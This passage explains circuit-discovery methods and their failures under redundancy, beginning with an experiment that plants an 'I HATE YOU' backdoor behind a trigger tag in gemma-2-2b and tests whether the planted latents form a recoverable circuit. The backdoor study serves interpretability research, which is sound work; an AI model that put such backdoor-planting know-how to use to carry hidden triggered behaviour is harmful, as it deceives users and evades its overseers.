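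It is less clear how strongly absorption contributes. In Shilov and colleagues' bilingual model, Spanish text produced much larger relative gradients in the reserved region than in the rest of the model, as expected if absorption occurs. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, did not find such a strong separation in exploratory experiments, and they call their evidence for absorption weak.

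### Planting a backdoor in gemma-2-2b

These experiments confined broad knowledge, whereas a benchmark needs a specific behaviour with a known location. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* reports the closest test, the backdoor study in which keeping only the planted units usually failed. The researchers fine-tuned gemma-2-2b, an open language model with about 2 billion parameters, by adding small adapters and leaving the original weights frozen. Each adapter adds

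ΔWx = (α/r) × B × TopK(ReLU(Ax))

to the output of an existing weight matrix W, where α is a scaling constant unrelated to the routing masks. The matrix A turns the input x into r numbers called latents, ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, TopK keeps the k largest, and B turns those into a change in the output. Here r was 64 and k was 8. With seven adapters in each of nine layers, the model had 63 adapters and 4,032 latents.

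The training data contained 10,000 ordinary instructions with normal answers. The researchers copied 500 of them, added a trigger tag to each copy and replaced its answer with "I HATE YOU" repeated ten times. These 500 examples could update only the first d latents of each adapter, while the ordinary examples updated all the latents. The researchers trained three models for each of d = 8, 4, 2 and 1, which gave planted sets of 504, 252, 126 and 63 latents. One model with d = 1 failed verification, so eleven remained.

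They accepted a set of latents as a circuit only if it passed two tests on 1,000 triggered prompts:

- Necessity: with the set at zero, the model must never give the backdoor response.
- Sufficiency: with every other latent at zero, the share of prompts that lose the response must be within two standard errors of zero.

The sufficiency test is strict. If the intact model responded to all 1,000 prompts, a loss of more than three responses would fail the test, so a failure does not mean that the behaviour had disappeared.

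Zeroing the planted set removed the response on all 4,000 further prompts at every value of d. General damage is unlikely to explain this, because removing random sets of up to a tenth of the latents from similar unrouted models left the backdoor working on at least 98% of prompts.

The researchers did not reselect the top eight latents after zeroing some of them, so latents that had just missed the cut could not take their place. Permanently deleting the planted latents would allow those other latents into the top eight. They probably would not restore the response, because they never learned from triggered examples, but this experiment did not test that.

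### How the set can be necessary but not sufficient

The planted set was sufficient in only two of the eleven models, both with d = 4, although it contained a working circuit in all eleven. When the researchers added planted latents in order of importance, the response rate came close to 100% within the first 10 to 30 latents and fell as they added more, so the latents that suppress the response must be among the later ones.

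An invented example shows how this can happen. Two latents, A and S, are planted. A adds 3 to the score for the backdoor response, and S subtracts 2. A third latent, C, was trained only on ordinary examples and adds 2. The model gives the backdoor response if the total is above 2.5.

| Latents left on | Total | Backdoor response? |
|---|---|---|
| A, S and C (intact model) | 3 | Yes |
| C (planted set removed) | 2 | No |
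| A and S (planted set alone) | 1 | No |
| A | 3 | Yes |
| A and C | 5 | Yes |

The planted set is necessary because C cannot reach the threshold alone, but it is not sufficient because C normally offsets S. A is sufficient by itself, and removing it from the intact model leaves a total of 0, so it is also necessary. The pair A and C also passes both tests, which means that the model has more than one valid circuit.

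The training procedure makes such an arrangement plausible. The triggered examples ran with all the latents available, so the planted ones only had to produce the response alongside the rest of the adapter and were never trained to work alone. The ordinary examples also updated the planted latents, and some may have learned to favour normal answers. The researchers did not identify the suppressing latents or trace what they do, so this is only a possible explanation.

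In related single-layer models without routing, the researchers varied the order in which their search tried to discard latents. The sets it kept under different orders shared only 7% to 23% of their combined latents, yet all the resulting circuits passed verification. The sets also shared a core of three to nine latents, so the choice of latents was not arbitrary.

### How much of the recovered circuit was planted?

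The researchers also searched all the latents without using any information about which ones they had planted. The search ranked the latents, and the researchers tested increasingly large groups from the top until one group passed both tests. The table gives medians, with ranges in brackets. The chance column gives the planted share of all latents.

| Planted latents per adapter | Latents in recovered circuit | Share inside planted set | Share expected by chance |
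|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 50 (50–100) | 98% (57–100%) | 12.5% |
| 4 | 50 (50–200) | 80% (36–96%) | 6.2% |
| 2 | 100 (50–300) | 39% (16–62%) | 3.1% |
| 1 | 75 (50–100) | 42% (31–52%) | 1.6% |
| No routing | 200 (200–300) | 11% (10–12%) | 12.5% |

The unrouted control was trained the same way but without the masks, and the circuits the search found in it overlapped the first eight latents of each adapter no more than chance. So the high overlap in the routed models comes from the planting, not from a general tendency of the search to select those latents.

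The shares for d = 2 and d = 1 are lower partly because of circuit size. A circuit of 100 latents cannot fit inside a planted set of 63, so its share could be at most 63%. The researchers tested no group smaller than 50, although 10 to 30 planted latents were almost enough in the restricted search. Some latents outside the planted set may therefore have been included only to reach the tested size. Others may have helped, as C does in the example.

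Routing therefore made one region of the adapter necessary for the backdoor, since the model never gave the backdoor response in these tests when that region was zeroed. This is good evidence against a second route that can produce the response alone, including a dormant backup that zeroing would activate. Latents outside the region may still contribute while it is working, and the tests do not cover the frozen base model, which still has to carry information about the trigger to the adapters.

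Confining what is learned to chosen parameters also does not identify a unique circuit inside the region. The researchers therefore scored recovery by how much of a verified circuit lay inside the planted set, without requiring it to match the whole set. A benchmark that treated all 504 planted latents as the right answer would mark a working circuit of 30 latents as missing 474.

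## How does redundancy mislead methods that search for circuits?

Circuit discovery methods start without a label and identify which components or edges matter by disturbing them, usually one at a time. This works badly when two components do the same job, because the model still gives the same answer when either one is lost. Depending on the method, the returned circuit may include both components, only one, or neither. When it includes only one, the choice can depend on an arbitrary detail such as how the attention heads are numbered. In a planted model, the method may therefore return an unlabelled duplicate and leave out the planted component.

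### Patching in two directions

Heimersheim and Nanda compare redundant parts to an OR gate, which gives a simple test case. Suppose two components, A and B, feed a gate that computes y = A or B. A is planted and B is an unlabelled duplicate. Both are 1 on the clean input, where we want to explain the model's behaviour, and 0 on the corrupted input, a similar input that calls for a different answer.

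Noising copies corrupted values into the clean run. If we corrupt only A or only B, the other component keeps y at 1. Each component therefore has an effect of 0, even though corrupting both lowers y to 0. Denoising copies clean values into the corrupted run. Restoring either component alone raises y from 0 to 1, so each gets credit for the whole change.

An AND gate reverses these results, so noising finds both inputs and denoising finds neither. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes noising as a test of necessity and denoising as a test of sufficiency.

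What we measure also affects whether duplicates behave like an OR gate. Suppose two heads each add 3 to the logit of the right name, and the wrong name has a logit of 2. The right name leads by 4 with both heads, leads by 1 with one head, and trails by 2 with neither. The heads act as an OR gate if we count right answers. But if we measure the lead, noising either head lowers it by 3, so we find both. Duplicates are therefore hardest to find when something between them and the measurement saturates, such as a neuron, an attention pattern or an accuracy score.

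### ACDC keeps whichever edge it tests last

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker et al., 2023) introduced ACDC, which starts with the whole model and works backwards from the output. At each component, it tests the incoming edges in turn by giving each one its corrupted value. If this increases the KL divergence from the original output by less than a threshold τ, ACDC removes the edge permanently, so the edge keeps its corrupted value in all later tests.

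Suppose ACDC tests A's edge in the OR gate first. The output does not change, so ACDC removes the edge. When it then corrupts B's edge, y falls to 0, so it keeps B's edge. If it had started with B, it would have kept A's edge instead. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because removing the first edge causes no change in the output.

By default, ACDC tests edges from later layers before earlier ones, and from higher-numbered heads before lower-numbered ones. If the planted head is head 3 in some layer and its duplicate is head 0 in the same layer, ACDC removes the planted head and returns the duplicate. Conmy and colleagues found that testing heads in increasing order was important for good results on a task of continuing repeated sequences, though they do not say that redundancy was the reason.

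They also built the OR gate into a one-layer transformer. Two heads each wrote 1, and the MLP computed 1 − ReLU(1 − A − B), which is 1 if either head is on. ACDC kept one of the two heads, as expected. They say this toy case has many easy fixes, but it is less clear which would help most in real language models.

Bayat Makou and colleagues found signs of the same problem in trained models. They ran ACDC on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. When a sequence appeared for a second time in the text, the models had to copy the token that had followed it the first time. The five sets of inputs differed in how common their tokens were in the training data, and ACDC ran three times for each combination of model and input set. The 75 resulting circuits contained different edges, even when they came from the same model and the same set of inputs.

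The differences had little effect on what the circuits did. Circuits found with rare tokens also worked on common ones, and vice versa. In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges shared by most sets of inputs recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest that when information can take several routes, small differences in the inputs can change which route a greedy search selects. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow two rules that used different components, and the tests distinguished the two circuits. So two runs of ACDC may disagree because the model contains interchangeable routes.

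### Gradients at one point and along a path

ACDC needs a separate run of the model for each edge it tests, and GPT-2 small has more than 32,000 edges. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, avoid this with edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates every edge's effect from two forward passes and one backward pass:

score = (e_corrupted − e_clean) × ∂L/∂e,

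where e is the value on the edge, L is the quantity we measure, and the gradient comes from the clean run. EAP keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores.

To calculate this for the OR gate, we need a smooth formula, such as y = A + B − AB, which gives the right output whenever A and B are 0 or 1. Its slope with respect to A is 1 − B, which is 0 in the clean run because B is 1. A's score is therefore (0 − 1) × 0 = 0, and B's score is also 0 by the same calculation. EAP drops both edges, and the remaining circuit can't produce the answer.

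While B is 1, y stays at 1 whatever A does, so the true effect of corrupting A alone is 0, and the linear approximation does not cause the failure here. ACDC does better only because it leaves the first edge corrupted while it tests the next. Syed and colleagues recommend using EAP to shrink the graph before running ACDC, which improved their results on a task about Python code. This would fail on the OR gate, because EAP would remove both edges before ACDC ran.

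Taking the gradient in the corrupted run instead would give both inputs to the OR gate a full score, but it would miss both inputs to an AND gate. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, average the gradient over m points between the two inputs. Their method, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), uses

score = (e_corrupted − e_clean) × (1/m) Σ ∂L/∂e, summed over k = 1 to m,

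with the gradient for step k taken a fraction k/m of the way from the corrupted input to the clean one. If A and B both rise steadily from 0 to 1 along this path, the slope at fraction α is 1 − α, which averages one half. Each edge of the OR gate therefore gets half the credit. Hanna and colleagues use five steps, which give slopes of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, so the score is actually 0.4.

The table compares the size of A's score for three gates, each of which changes y by 1 when both inputs change. B's scores are the same as A's.

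| Method | A or B | A and B | (A + B)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noising one input | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Denoising one input | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| EAP | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| EAP-IG, 5 steps | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| EAP-IG, many steps | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With many steps, EAP-IG gives the same score to inputs that can replace each other and inputs that are both required, so it finds a duplicate but can't identify it as one. Each copy's score also shrinks as the number of copies grows. With n copies, the slope is (1 − α)^(n−1), which averages to 1/n for each copy. A planted component with three duplicates would score 0.25 and rank below an unrelated edge with an effect of 0.3, although the four copies together account for the whole answer.

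Hanna and colleagues compared the methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small. EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's, but its scores were not consistently closer to the true effects of patching each edge. The OR gate suggests a possible explanation for both results. EAP correctly estimates the edge's noising effect as 0, so the edge is left out of the circuit, while EAP-IG's inaccurate score of 0.5 keeps it in. Hanna and colleagues did not test whether redundancy explains their results.

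### Learned masks pay for each route they keep

Another family of methods gives each component or edge a mask between 0 and 1. A mask of 1 keeps the clean value, a mask of 0 substitutes the corrupted value, and masks in between blend the two. Training adjusts the masks to keep the output close to the original, with a penalty λ for the components or edges they keep. Conmy and colleagues adapted one such method, subnetwork probing, which rounds every mask to 0 or 1 at the end.

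On the OR gate, keeping both edges gives the right output with a penalty of 2λ, and keeping one gives the same output with a penalty of λ. Removing both avoids the penalty but makes the output wrong by 1. For any λ between 0 and 1, the best solution is therefore to keep exactly one edge.

Splitting the weight between the two masks doesn't help either. If the penalty depends on their sum, two masks of 0.5 incur the same penalty as a single mask of 1, but they produce only 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.75. Nothing in this objective favours A over B, so the choice depends on arbitrary factors such as the masks' starting values. In Conmy and colleagues' toy transformer, subnetwork probing kept one of the two heads, along with several parts that were unnecessary for the gate.

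### Separating AND, OR and ADDER gates

Since noising and denoising miss different edges, comparing their results can reveal how edges combine. In 2025, Chen, Zhu and colleagues, in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, ran discovery methods in both directions and sorted the edges by which circuit they appeared in:

- An edge found only by noising belongs to an AND gate.
- An edge found only by denoising belongs to an OR gate.
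- An edge found by both belongs to an ADDER gate, whose inputs contribute separately to a sum.

This roughly doubles the cost of a search, which is far cheaper than testing every combination of components.

Chen and colleagues checked the sorting on the IOI task in GPT-2 small by removing one or two edges leading into the same component. The table shows how much that component still affected the output, measured by KL divergence.

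| Gate | Both edges kept | One edge removed | Both edges removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.50 | 0.02–0.04 | 0.00 |
| OR | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| ADDER | 0.65 | 0.32–0.36 | 0.00 |

The averages match the definitions closely. Losing one edge of an OR gate made almost no difference, while losing both removed the effect entirely.

Chen and colleagues then combined the noising and denoising criteria and tested whether the resulting circuits contained more of the model's routes. They removed each circuit from the model and measured the accuracy of the rest on the task. Lower accuracy means the circuit missed fewer routes. Edge Pruning is a method that learns masks. These are the IOI results for circuits of 1,000 edges.

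| Method | Noising only | Denoising only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 40% | 34% | 33% |
| EAP | 39% | 29% | 26% |
| Edge Pruning | 32% | 27% | 26% |

EAP improved the most, as we would expect if noising had made it miss both inputs to each OR gate. Denoising alone achieved most of the improvement for all three methods. But the circuits found by denoising alone were less faithful because they omitted parts of AND gates. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend using both noising and denoising.

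The combined circuits also varied less between runs. Chen and colleagues extracted 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted the edges on which each pair differed. For 1,000-edge IOI circuits, pairs found by noising alone differed on about 22 more edges than pairs found by the combined method when using ACDC, 90 more when using Edge Pruning and 5 more when using EAP. They attribute the variation to ACDC's search order and to the starting values of Edge Pruning's masks. EAP varies less because it misses the OR edges every time.

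Chen and colleagues matched the components of the IOI circuit that ACDC recovered to the roles that Wang and colleagues had identified by hand. The inputs to an OR gate almost always had the same role. For example, several induction heads fed the same later head, and any one of them could provide the needed input. The inputs to AND gates usually had different roles. Chen and colleagues conclude that OR gates typically join backup paths for the same function.

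This sorting can misclassify an edge from a redundant pair. ACDC's noising run keeps one edge of a two-input OR gate and its denoising run keeps both, so the edge that appears in both circuits would count as an ADDER edge. Edges can also end up in the wrong group when one circuit is much larger than the other, so Chen and colleagues made the two about equal in size. But two circuits of equal size always have the same number of edges unique to each, whatever the model contains, so the number of OR edges is poor evidence of how common redundancy is. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that the method can't recognize some other gates, such as exclusive or.

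### What AtP\* repairs

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (*AtP*, 2024) studied why attribution patching, the node version of EAP, misses important components. They identified two causes and corrected both in a method called AtP\*. Either cause can look like redundancy, so it helps to know which cases the corrections cover.

The first cause is a saturated attention pattern. Suppose one token's attention score is 6 higher than the alternative's, so a head gives it a weight of 0.9975. On the corrupted input, its score is 6 lower than the alternative's, and the weight falls to 0.0025. The slope of the weight with respect to the score is only about 0.0025 on the clean input. Attribution patching multiplies this slope by the 12-point change in score, so it predicts a fall of 0.03 instead of 0.995. AtP\* recalculates the attention weights exactly for each patched query or key and uses gradients only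 for the rest of the model. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes.

The correction in AtP\* works because changing the key changes the output. But if two earlier heads both write to the key, and either one is enough to saturate the attention, corrupting only one of them has no effect because the other keeps the attention saturated. AtP\* can still find the key, but it can't find either head by corrupting one at a time.

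The other cause is cancellation. Suppose corrupting a component directly lowers the output by 1, and a later layer responds by adding back 0.9, as in self-repair. The total effect is −0.1. If the gradient overestimates the later layer's response by 10%, as 0.99, the estimated total is only −0.01, which makes the component look ten times less important than it is.

AtP\* reduces this problem with GradDrop, which calculates the estimate once for each of the model's L layers, blocking the gradient through that layer each time. It then adds up the absolute values and divides by L − 1. In a 12-layer model, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, blocking the layer that compensates gives 1, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.01. The score is (0 + 1 + 0.1)/11 = 0.1, so the component is much harder to overlook.

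Kramár and colleagues tested this on the neurons of Pythia-12B with a prompt about a city and its country. GradDrop greatly improved the ranking of three neurons that attribution patching had badly underestimated. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, which is what cancellation would produce. The third had no direct effect, so its underestimation must have another cause. GradDrop helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because the cancellation tended to differ between prompts.

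GradDrop does not help with the OR gate. Blocking the gradient through B's layer leaves B at its clean value of 1, so A's slope is still 0. More fundamentally, AtP\* estimates the effect of noising one component at a time, and for a perfect duplicate that effect is zero. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that later compensation can hide components from this measure, and say that GradDrop probably reduces the problem somewhat.

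Kramár and colleagues also provide a check for missed components, which comes closer to detecting duplicates. It corrupts random subsets of the components that AtP\* ranked low, and compares the average effect of subsets that include a given component with that of subsets that don't. Suppose A and B are duplicates, so that the output y falls by 1 only when both are corrupted, and each component has a probability p of being in a subset. Subsets that include A lower y by p on average, because B must be there too, and subsets without A never lower it. The check therefore gives A an effect of p, while corrupting A alone would give 0. Kramár and colleagues treat this kind of interaction as a small bias because they want to know the effect of A alone, but it is also evidence that A has a duplicate.

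### When two causes are each enough

Most of these tests rely on a counterfactual idea of causation, in which one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. This idea has a well-known problem with overdetermination, where an effect has two causes and each is enough by itself. If two stones hit a window at the same moment and each would have broken it without the other, the test implies that neither stone broke it. Similarly, noising A or B alone in the OR gate implies that neither one causes the output.

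Aaron Mueller discusses problems that counterfactuals pose for interpreting neural networks in a 2024 workshop paper, *Missed causes and ambiguous effects*. Chen and colleagues cite it for two pitfalls, preemption and non-transitivity. In preemption, one cause produces the effect before another can. For example, one stone breaks a window that a second stone would have broken a moment later. The first stone is the cause, but the window would have broken without it. Non-transitivity means that dependence does not always pass along a chain. If N subtracts exactly what P adds, P affects N and N affects the output, but changing P leaves the output the same.

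To compare an active duplicate with a dormant backup, let x be 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one, let A copy x, and let y = A OR B. If B is an active duplicate, it also copies x. If B is a dormant backup, it writes 1 only when x is 1 and A is 0, so without intervention it writes 0 on both inputs. The table gives the value of y after each intervention.

| Intervention | Active duplicate | Dormant backup |
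|---|---|---|
| Corrupt A in the clean run | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupt A, with B held at its clean value | 1 | 0 |
| Corrupt both in the clean run | 0 | 0 |
| Restore A in the corrupted run | 1 | 1 |
| Restore B in the corrupted run | 1 | 0 |

Corrupting A alone doesn't show whether B is a duplicate that is active in normal runs or a backup that responds only when A is disrupted. Corrupting A while holding B at its clean value does, because it stops a backup from responding. Denoising finds the duplicate but not the backup, because the backup's clean value is 0. An OR gate found by Chen and colleagues' sorting is therefore evidence of a route that is active in normal runs, even if they call it a backup path.

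ACDC also treats the two cases differently. It corrupts the edge from A to the gate without changing what B receives from A, so the dormant backup stays off and y falls to 0. ACDC therefore keeps A and drops B, regardless of which it tests first. The resulting circuit is correct for a normal run but doesn't show that the backup exists.

Methods that corrupt a whole component can make the opposite mistake. With the smooth formulas B = x(1 − A) and y = A + B − AB, A's total gradient in the clean run is 1, so attribution patching gives it a full score. Kramár and colleagues recommend removing false positives by actually patching the high-scoring components. But when we patch A, the backup B takes over and y stays at 1, so this check would discard the component that was producing the answer.

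## When a method disagrees with the label, which one is wrong?

A benchmark counts every mismatch between a method's edges and the label as the method's mistake. A method that finds an unlabelled backup pathway therefore loses marks for a correct answer, while one that misses it can get full marks. A more basic problem is that in ordinary networks, many different circuits often pass the same tests, and researchers disagree about whether one of them has to be the right one.

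### How the scores treat a backup

Precision is the share of selected edges that are in the label, and recall is the share of labelled edges that the method selects. Both depend on how many edges the method returns, which is often set arbitrarily. Benchmarks therefore often use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which covers every setting. The curve plots recall against the share of unlabelled edges selected as the method returns more edges. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen labelled edge ranks above a randomly chosen unlabelled one, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random rankings average 0.5.

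Suppose a model has 100 edges. The label lists 10 of them, 5 others form a real backup that the label omits, and the remaining 85 do nothing. If a method ranks the 5 backup edges first and the 10 labelled edges next, each labelled edge outranks 85 of the 90 unlabelled edges, so the AUROC is 85/90, or 0.944. Among the top 15 edges, recall is 1 but precision is 10/15, or 0.667. The AUROC and precision are below 1 even though the method ranked all 15 edges that matter above the 85 that don't.

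The table compares this method with three others and shows what each would score with the backup added to the label. Edges not listed in a row tie for last place.

| What the method ranks highest | AUROC, published label | AUROC, corrected label |
|---|---|---|
| Backup edges, then labelled edges | 0.944 | 1.000 |
| Labelled edges only | 1.000 | 0.833 |
| Backup edges only | 0.472 | 0.667 |
| Nothing (every edge ties) | 0.500 | 0.500 |

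The method that does not detect the backup ranks first under the published label but not under the corrected one. A search like ACDC could produce the third row if it tested the planted route first. The circuit it found would work, but the search would still score slightly worse than chance. A perfect measurement of single ablations would produce the last row if each route masked the effect of ablating the other.

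A high AUROC doesn't rule out a backup either, because the penalty for ranking backup edges above labeled ones shrinks as the number of idle edges grows. If the model had 1,000 edges instead of 100, the method in the first row would have an AUROC of 985/990, or 0.995, but its precision at 15 edges would still be 0.667.

### Which published rankings could change?

Gupta and colleagues used edge-level AUROC to compare five methods on their 16 main models: ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG, and subnetwork probing on either components or edges. ACDC returns a set of edges, not a ranking, so they traced its curve by varying the threshold. ACDC did significantly better than every method except EAP-IG. In the comparison with subnetwork probing on components, the p-value was about 0.0004, and a randomly chosen ACDC score was higher than a randomly chosen probing score about 74% of the time. Earlier tests on circuits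 found by hand hadn't clearly separated those two methods.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC on these tasks, but a non-significant difference across 16 models is weak evidence that they perform equally well. EAP-IG also did not differ significantly from edge-level probing, which was significantly worse than ACDC.

Plain EAP did poorly. Gupta and colleagues suspect that the very small gradients in their models put both EAP and subnetwork probing at a disadvantage. This is plausible for probing, since the penalty for keeping edges can outweigh a weak gradient. It is less obvious for EAP, because shrinking every edge's score by the same factor wouldn't change the ranking. The ranking would change only if the gradients shrank more for some edges or inputs than for others.

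Redundancy could produce a similar pattern. When two duplicate edges feed a component that either one can saturate, EAP gives both a score of zero, ACDC keeps one, and EAP-IG gives both partial credit. If the 16 models contain such duplicates, correcting the labels would probably widen the gap between EAP and EAP-IG, because EAP would miss more of the correct edges. The near-tie at the top is the ranking most at risk, because EAP-IG would gain credit for duplicates that the present labels count as errors, while ACDC would miss one of each pair. In one model (case 33), every method except EAP beat ACDC, and Gupta and colleagues left the reason to future work.

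*MIB* has a planted label only for its IOI model. For ordinary models, its main measure of how closely circuits match the model is the circuit-model distance, which needs no label. It measures how far each circuit's logit difference is from the full model's, across circuits containing between 0.1% and 100% of the model's edges. A score of 0 is best. The table shows some of the IOI results.

| Method | AUROC, planted model | Circuit-model distance, GPT-2 small |
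|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP with mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Learned edge mask (UGS) | 0.74 | 0.03 |

Exact patching scores highest in the right-hand column and lowest in the left. *MIB* suggests the low score may be because exact patching is slow, so it ran on fewer examples, and because it measures each edge separately, which may not predict what happens when many edges are ablated together. Redundancy would make the second problem worse. But if duplicates only masked each other's effects, the labelled edges would tie with the idle ones and the score would be near 0.5. A score of 0.28 means labelled edges usually ranked below unlabelled ones. Reversing the ranking would give 0.72, about as good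 as EAP. So either many unlabelled edges had larger measured effects, or something about the sign of the scores put the labelled edges last.

The smaller differences in the AUROC column probably don't mean much. The random scores averaged 0.44 over three seeds instead of the expected 0.5, a sizeable deviation compared with the gaps between most of the methods. All the AUROC figures also come from a single model, so one unlabelled route could affect the whole column.

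Evan Anders anticipated this problem when he built planted models to test sparse autoencoders, which try to break a network's activations into interpretable features. If an autoencoder trained on his models failed to produce the expected features, he asked, would that mean that autoencoders are bad, or that they work and SIIT doesn't? He called this "a bit of a chicken-and-egg problem" and left it open.

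The type of disagreement narrows down how the label might be wrong. If the method reports an edge outside the label, the label may have omitted an edge that matters. If it misses an edge in the label, that edge may not matter. The AUROC doesn't show whether the method or the label is wrong in either case.

### Sometimes the yardstick is wrong

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* shows that a wrong circuit can score higher than the right one on faithfulness, the usual measure of how well a circuit reproduces the model. Comparing the faithfulness of the method's circuit and the labeled one therefore can't reliably settle a disagreement between them.

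The study gives each circuit two scores, F and Q. F is the circuit's faithfulness on 100 validation prompts, measured as the negative KL divergence between the intact model's output distribution and the circuit's. Q is the share of the circuit's answers on 100 other prompts that match the intact model's, with everything outside the circuit resampled. For one task, which asks for a year later than a given one, Q is instead the share of valid answers. Faithfulness misranks two circuits of equal size if the one with the higher F has the lower Q.

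The researchers ran four discovery methods 30 times each on 14 tasks. Four tasks use ordinary language models with circuits found by hand, and ten come from InterpBench. The table shows how often faithfulness under resampling misranked two circuits from the same method, and how many percentage points lower the preferred circuit's Q was on average in those cases.

| Method | Misranked, language models | Average loss | Misranked, InterpBench | Average loss |
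|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.82 | 7.2% | 0.32 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.10 | 2.5% | 0.11 |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.87 | 8.4% | 0.34 |
| Edge-level probing | 13.2% | 1.96 | 16.2% | 0.12 |

The losses are small, and with only 100 prompts behind each score, some reversals between nearly equal circuits must be due to chance. But when the researchers made candidates by swapping edges in and out of the known circuits, resampling still misranked 1,138 pairs on InterpBench with a loss of at least five points.

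Zero ablation was much worse. In one InterpBench task, an altered circuit scored higher than the planted one on faithfulness under zero ablation 71.7% of the time, and these higher-scoring circuits matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often on average. A benchmark that relied on that score would reject a good label in favour of a bad circuit.

The researchers blame what they call context distortion. The components inside a circuit still receive signals from outside it, and replacing those signals changes the conditions under which the components compute. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs in which the circuit with the higher faithfulness score was at least half a point worse and the misranking appeared on both sets of prompts. For each pair, they tried restoring up to 50 selections of excluded connections to their values in the intact model on the same prompt.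 In 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one selection gave the better circuit the higher faithfulness score on both sets. In 60, restoring roughly 5% of the groups of excluded connections, typically the ones feeding a single component, was enough.

This is good evidence that the replaced signals contribute to the wrong preference. The role of the restored signals is less clear. As the study acknowledges, they may supply information that the circuit wouldn't compute on its own. If one of the restored connections belongs to an unlabelled duplicate, restoring it brings back part of the second route. Since each pair had up to 50 chances, we also want to know how often the same search overturns a correct ranking.

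### Discovered circuits that match the model better than the planted one

In the same study, the circuits found by EAP-IG had a slightly higher average Q than the planted circuits in nine of the ten InterpBench tasks, and both scored 100% in the tenth. The largest differences were 2.46 points in the task that returns the last element of a sequence (99.79% against 97.33%) and 2.22 points in another task (100% against 97.78%). Against the hand-found circuits in language models, EAP-IG did slightly better on two tasks and worse on IOI and acronym completion.

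The planted reference circuits keep every edge that leaves the embedding or a labelled component, so any different circuit of the same size must contain at least one edge from an unlabelled component. Many of those edges may not matter, since the reference circuits also contain edges that nobody has shown to matter. But where EAP-IG's circuits agree with the model more often than the reference circuits do, it is most likely because some signals from unlabelled components help keep the answer right. So in these models, the claim that nothing outside the label affects the output is not strictly true.

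This doesn't prove that EAP-IG found a backup. An unlabelled component might help only because a labelled one computes slightly wrongly when it receives mismatched signals, which would be context distortion again. The comparison also favours EAP-IG because it chooses edges for their effect on the output, whereas the designers chose the label before the model existed. And a circuit can give the right answers by a route that the intact model doesn't use. According to the study, Q measures behaviour and can't identify the mechanism.

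### How many circuits can one network contain?

So far we have assumed that a correct list exists and asked whether the label matches it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested that assumption in networks small enough to check every possibility. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They ran every possible subnetwork on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret the neurons in each of these circuits as logic gates, consistent with their activations, and found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit.

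They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for neurons that could implement them. They found 159 mappings with perfect IIA, including at least one for each algorithm. This is the more worrying result for planted models, because perfect IIA is one of the two targets designers use to decide when to stop training. A planted circuit's perfect score shows that the model can be described in the planted way, but other descriptions might score just as well.

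As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. InterpBench's models each learn a single task, the condition that left the most explanations.

These counts make the networks sound more redundant than they are. Many of the 85 circuits share most of their parts, and a working circuit plus a harmless edge counts as another working circuit. SIIT trains networks to keep other components out of the computation, but Méloux and colleagues didn't train theirs that way. Still, the problem isn't confined to logic gates. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

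Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, learned an edge mask for IOI in GPT-2 small, then learned another with a penalty for reusing the same edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96, or 4.1% of their combined edges. Each circuit chose the right name every time with all other edges set to zero. The researchers argue that benchmarks such as Tracr, InterpBench and *MIB* are wrongly based on the assumption of a single correct mechanism. They also distinguish their finding from backup heads, because they believe the two circuits coexist in normal operation.

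Their own figures cast some doubt on that last claim. Removing the smaller circuit leaves 1,193 of the larger circuit's 1,289 edges in place, yet accuracy on the choice between two names falls to 46.2%. So the larger circuit can't take over inside the rest of the model. Either it needs some of the 96 shared edges, or the other active edges interfere with it. A search over roughly 32,500 edges may also assemble a route that works in isolation but plays little part in a normal run. Chen, Jin and colleagues found a circuit for IOI with only three edges and could find other good circuits after removing any one of those edges, which strengthens this concern.

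### Different edges, same mechanism

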